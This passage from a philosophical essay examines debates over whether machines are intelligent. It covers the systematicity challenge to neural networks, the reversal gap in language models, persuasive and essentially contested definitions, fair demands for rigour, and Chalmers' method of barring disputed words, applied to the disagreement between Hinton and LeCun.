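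The older theory has a simple explanation. The thoughts that John loves the girl and that the girl loves John consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, so a mind that has the parts and the rules for combining them can have both thoughts. In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, each thought might have its own unit, and nothing required a network with one unit to have the other. A connectionist could always include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded a mechanism that would explain why nature produces only systematic minds. They thought networks might show how a brain implements a system of symbols, or might handle a limited range of statistical tasks.

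This is a better argument than the label suggests. It makes a claim that evidence could refute, as Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledged in the case of animals. They were "prepared to bet" that no ordinary animal can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle without also being able to learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They cited little evidence for systematicity, but a commenter on the 2010 blog post defends them as relying on what every psychologist already knew. That defence is fair enough for simple sentences, for the same reason that nobody runs a study to show that people who can add 2 to 3 can also add 3 to 2.

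Their claim was weaker when they extended it to reasoning, where they expected people who can draw one inference to be able to draw others of the same logical form. The psychologist Peter Wason had devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides might be E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule, only about one person in ten correctly chooses E and 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a task of the same form. The cards stood for people drinking beer, drinking Coke, aged 22 and aged 16, and the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19. About three-quarters correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

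Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that people have the ability in both cases but make mistakes with letters and numbers. If so, they should accept the same excuse for networks. A system of symbols could also have a rule that lets "John" appear only before the verb, so that it could represent John loving the girl but not the girl loving John. Aizawa, who helped to propose the mark of the cognitive, argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's own theory needs an extra assumption to exclude such cases, just as connectionism does.

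It was also hard to tell what would satisfy their demand. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin describes a dilemma for connectionists. If they can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a system of symbols out of a network, they have no alternative to the older theory. They therefore need a network that is systematic without implementing a system of symbols. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to represent structure in networks, something Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed they avoided. By 1994, according to *On being systematically connectionist*, researchers had offered quite a number of models as answers to the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they met it.

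The models' designers are partly to blame. Fodor and McLaughlin had clarified the condition in 1990, when they said that in a system of symbols, the parts of a complex symbol are present whenever the whole symbol is.

Later experiments show that Fodor and Pylyshyn had identified a real weakness. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on commands such as "walk twice" and "jump", and found that the networks almost never carried out "jump twice" correctly. In 2023 they trained a network on a long series of small invented languages. After seeing a few examples of a new language, it combined the words about as well as people did and made similar mistakes. Tim Woydt and colleagues replied in 2025 that the network managed this only in a very narrow setting, and that no network had yet learned to combine parts as people do.

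Language models have had gaps too. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the reverse questions, which named the parent and asked for the celebrity. This is a gap in recall, though it resembles the one Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. A model can usually reverse a fact that it reads in its instructions, and people who know the alphabet also struggle to recite it backwards. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) still describes models that solve research-level mathematics problems but get confused by simple reversals of word order, or claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

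Fodor and Pylyshyn were right to ask how a network could be systematic, and connectionists learned something by trying to answer. But Fodor and Pylyshyn underestimated what networks could do, at least as a technology. They took networks to be doing statistical inference, and they doubted that much of thinking consists of it. Networks trained largely to predict the next word now translate, write programs and solve hard mathematics problems. This doesn't show that human minds, which were the subject of their paper, work the same way. But it would have been a serious mistake to stop building networks in 1988 because of that paper.

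### "I can see it isn't intelligent"

A supporter of the recognition view doesn't demand definitions, but she can dismiss an opponent even more quickly than someone who does. Connectionists could at least try to build the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. An opponent who hears "I can see it isn't intelligent" has nothing to build or refute. If he lists what the machine can do, she can read the list and say that she still doesn't see any intelligence.

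Facchin finds the same habit among philosophers who look for a mark of the cognitive. José Luis Bermúdez and Lawrence Shapiro, for example, each assert almost without argument that cognition must involve representations, because they can't see how it could be otherwise. But some researchers have built successful models that don't use representations. Facchin counts Fodor and Pylyshyn among these philosophers too, saying they found it intuitive that all cognition is systematic. That seems slightly harsh, because they gave examples anyone can check.

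Saying "I can see that it *is* intelligent" is no better than using a demand for rigour to dismiss opponents. When OpenAI's president said of AGI, "I think we're there", anyone who thought otherwise could disagree but had no criterion for testing the claim.

Recognition still has some value. If two people can both see that a thermostat isn't intelligent, neither needs to give a reason. But when they see different things, saying what they see only restates the disagreement, and it helps to give a reason that someone else can examine. Maudlin gave one when he described a machine that looks up its replies. The linguist Emily Bender, who refuses to call language models intelligent, also gives one when she argues that nobody can learn meaning from the form of text alone. Other people have found faults in both arguments, which they could not have done if Maudlin and Bender had only said what they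 saw.

### A poet, a champion and an ox

In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions, which change what a word describes but keep the praise or blame it carries, so that people redirect their admiration without noticing. One of his examples is critics who said that Alexander Pope was not a poet. They knew that Pope wrote verse, but they were using "poet" in a narrower sense that excluded him, and since the word was a compliment, they were lowering his standing.

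The word "intelligent" is also a compliment, so people can use a definition of it to give or withhold praise. A critic who says that *true* intelligence requires a body denies the compliment to language models, while a company that calls its product intelligent because it answers questions claims the compliment for itself. Either might be right about how we should use the word, but they would still need to give a reason for admiring or trusting the things they include, because a definition doesn't supply one.

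Stevenson's account makes arguments about words look like attempts at influence. In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie offered a more generous explanation. He imagined a sport in which the champions are the team that plays best, whatever the scores. One team bowls fast, another bowls accurately, and each has supporters who sincerely believe that its style is best. The supporters could argue for ever, although they all know the rules and have watched the same matches. Gallie called concepts like this essentially contested, and thought that art and democracy were among them. People use such a concept to praise something with several parts, which they can rank differently. He also required the rival parties to accept the same original example as their model.

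*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) finds that the concept of AGI has several of Gallie's features. The concept expresses approval and is complex, people revise it as new cases appear, and rivals know that they are competing over it. The paper leaves open whether the rivals share an original example. Its main prediction is that evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the disagreement.

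Aguilera Briones tests this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on performance but failed under those based on Chollet's learning efficiency or on a profile of human abilities. Definitions based on economic value could not settle the claim without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and says others still need to check the method.

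The prediction seems right for now, since people who agreed about Astra's scores still disagreed about whether it was AGI. But it may not always hold. A machine that was better than people at everything would meet nearly all the rival definitions, just as the supporters in Gallie's example would stop arguing if one team bowled both faster and more accurately than the other. Calling intelligence "essentially contested" can also become an excuse, because someone who is losing an argument about it can claim that nobody could ever win.

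In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a simpler fault, which he called an isolated demand for rigour. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Perry about Heraclitus, who is supposed to have said that nobody can step into the same river twice. Suppose a neighbour takes an ox that Heraclitus bought last year, arguing that it has changed since then and so isn't the ox he bought. Heraclitus would quickly find a looser idea of sameness that let him keep it. Somebody who applied the strict idea only to other people's oxen could use it to justify stealing them.

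Alexander's point also applies to intelligence testing. A critic might reject IQ scores because nobody has defined intelligence, but then cite a happiness survey, even though nobody has defined happiness either.

### What a fair demand looks like

Nguyen argues that AI has too little conceptual rigour, by which he means clear and consistent use of terms. He thinks concepts determine what researchers try to explain and what they count as evidence. Because AI never had a shared idea of intelligence, each research programme tended to judge its own progress, and people changed what counted as intelligence when machines succeeded at tasks that had once seemed hard.

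Nguyen's own history of the field suggests that it can do without much clarity about what intelligence means. The 1956 workshop proposal that gave AI its name didn't try to define intelligence, because its purpose was to get funding, and Nguyen says that modern AI has advanced mainly through trial and error. He thinks a universal definition is probably unrealistic, and instead lists features such as learning, planning, knowledge and efficiency. In practice, he asks people to say which feature they mean. He accepts that this won't end their disagreements, but expects it to make them more precise.

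A fair demand for rigour applies to both sides. Someone who won't let others call a language model intelligent without an exact definition should not call her dog intelligent without one. She may still ask for different evidence in the two cases. Maudlin wants more evidence from a language model than from an alien because the model learned by imitating people, and he could apply that rule to anything with the same history. Asking for more evidence is unfair when the person asking can't name a relevant difference between the cases.

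Anyone who demands rigour should be able to say what would satisfy the demand. Pfungst could have said that he would believe Clever Hans could add if the horse answered correctly when nobody present knew the answer. The dogmatic sceptics Chen and colleagues complain about, who demand more after every success, can't name a result that would satisfy them. Feser's demand for an account of what intelligence is would be easier to assess if he gave an example of an account of some other everyday word that he considers good enough. Socrates is open to the same complaint, since he rejects one definition after another without offering any that he accepts.

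Finally, meeting the demand should affect some conclusion. Jakobson's reply to Fodor was good because the argument about grammars, even if it had been sound, would probably not have changed the analysis of folk epics. Similarly, a school can check whether a language model marks essays as accurately as teachers do by comparing the marks. It would learn nothing more about accuracy from a definition of intelligence. But a government that planned to regulate "intelligent machines" would have to say what the phrase meant, because the meaning would determine which companies had to obey.

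A critic who fails one of these tests may still have found a fault. Chomsky's complaint that Schank's theory was uninteresting doesn't show whether Schank's programs understood anything, and they may well not have. The tests only show whether a demand is a good enough reason to stop discussing the opponent's work.

### Barring the word "intelligent"

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, once came across some friends arguing about whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk, and as the man walks round the tree to see it, the squirrel moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. James answered that the man does go round the squirrel if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being first in front of it, then at its side, then behind it. Once the friends had separated the two meanings, they had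 nothing left to disagree about.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a general method in his 2011 article *Verbal Disputes*. The two parties stop using the disputed word, then look for a sentence from the original dispute that they still disagree about. If they find one, at least part of their disagreement was about more than the word; otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, had suggested much the same exercise in 2008 under the name "taboo your words", after a party game in which players must describe a thing without using the obvious words for it. He applied it to the question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Without the word "sound", one person says that the tree makes the air vibrate and the other says that nobody hears it, and both are right. Yudkowsky also bars synonyms, since replacing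 "sound" with "noise" would achieve nothing.

Nguyen describes a disagreement about language models that suits this method. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton thinks they are intelligent, understand language and have experiences in the same way as people do. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, has said that current AI systems are not as smart as a house cat, because they can't plan or reason well and don't understand the world. We could apply the method by barring "intelligent", and also "smart" and "understand", because the last two would restart the same argument.

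LeCun's comparison of language models with cats then divides into claims about specific abilities. A cat can judge a jump onto an unfamiliar shelf, while a language model without a body can't jump at all, but only the model can explain a tax form. Hinton and LeCun would presumably accept all of this, so they must disagree about something else.

The remaining claim, about planning, might be restated without the barred words as the claim that the models can't work out a series of steps to reach a goal in a situation they haven't met before. Researchers can test this. The games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, partly test it, and later models did well on them. LeCun could reply that he meant plans in the physical world, such as getting round furniture in a strange room. That would be a different claim, which researchers could test with robots.

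"Understand the world" needs a more precise definition. It could mean that a model correctly predicts what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table, which most current models can do in words. It could also mean that the model makes the prediction from some internal representation of objects and how they move, rather than from patterns in sentences about falling glasses. Hinton and LeCun could easily agree about the first and disagree about the second. To settle the second question, researchers would have to look inside the model, much as they would to decide whether a systematic network contains symbols.

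Hinton's claim that the models have experiences can also be made without the word "intelligent". It is much harder to test, and nobody has put it into simpler terms that both sides accept. Chalmers expects this problem with a few basic concepts. People may still have a real disagreement about them even though they can't restate it in other words.

Suppose that Hinton and LeCun came to agree about the planning, the glass, the internal representations and the experiences, but still disagreed about whether to call the model intelligent. That would be a verbal dispute by Chalmers' method. They might still care about it, because people are more willing to trust and pay for something they call intelligent. But it would be better to argue directly about whether, for example, a bank should let the model decide who gets a loan. They would need to know how often the model makes mistakes and who would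 notice them.
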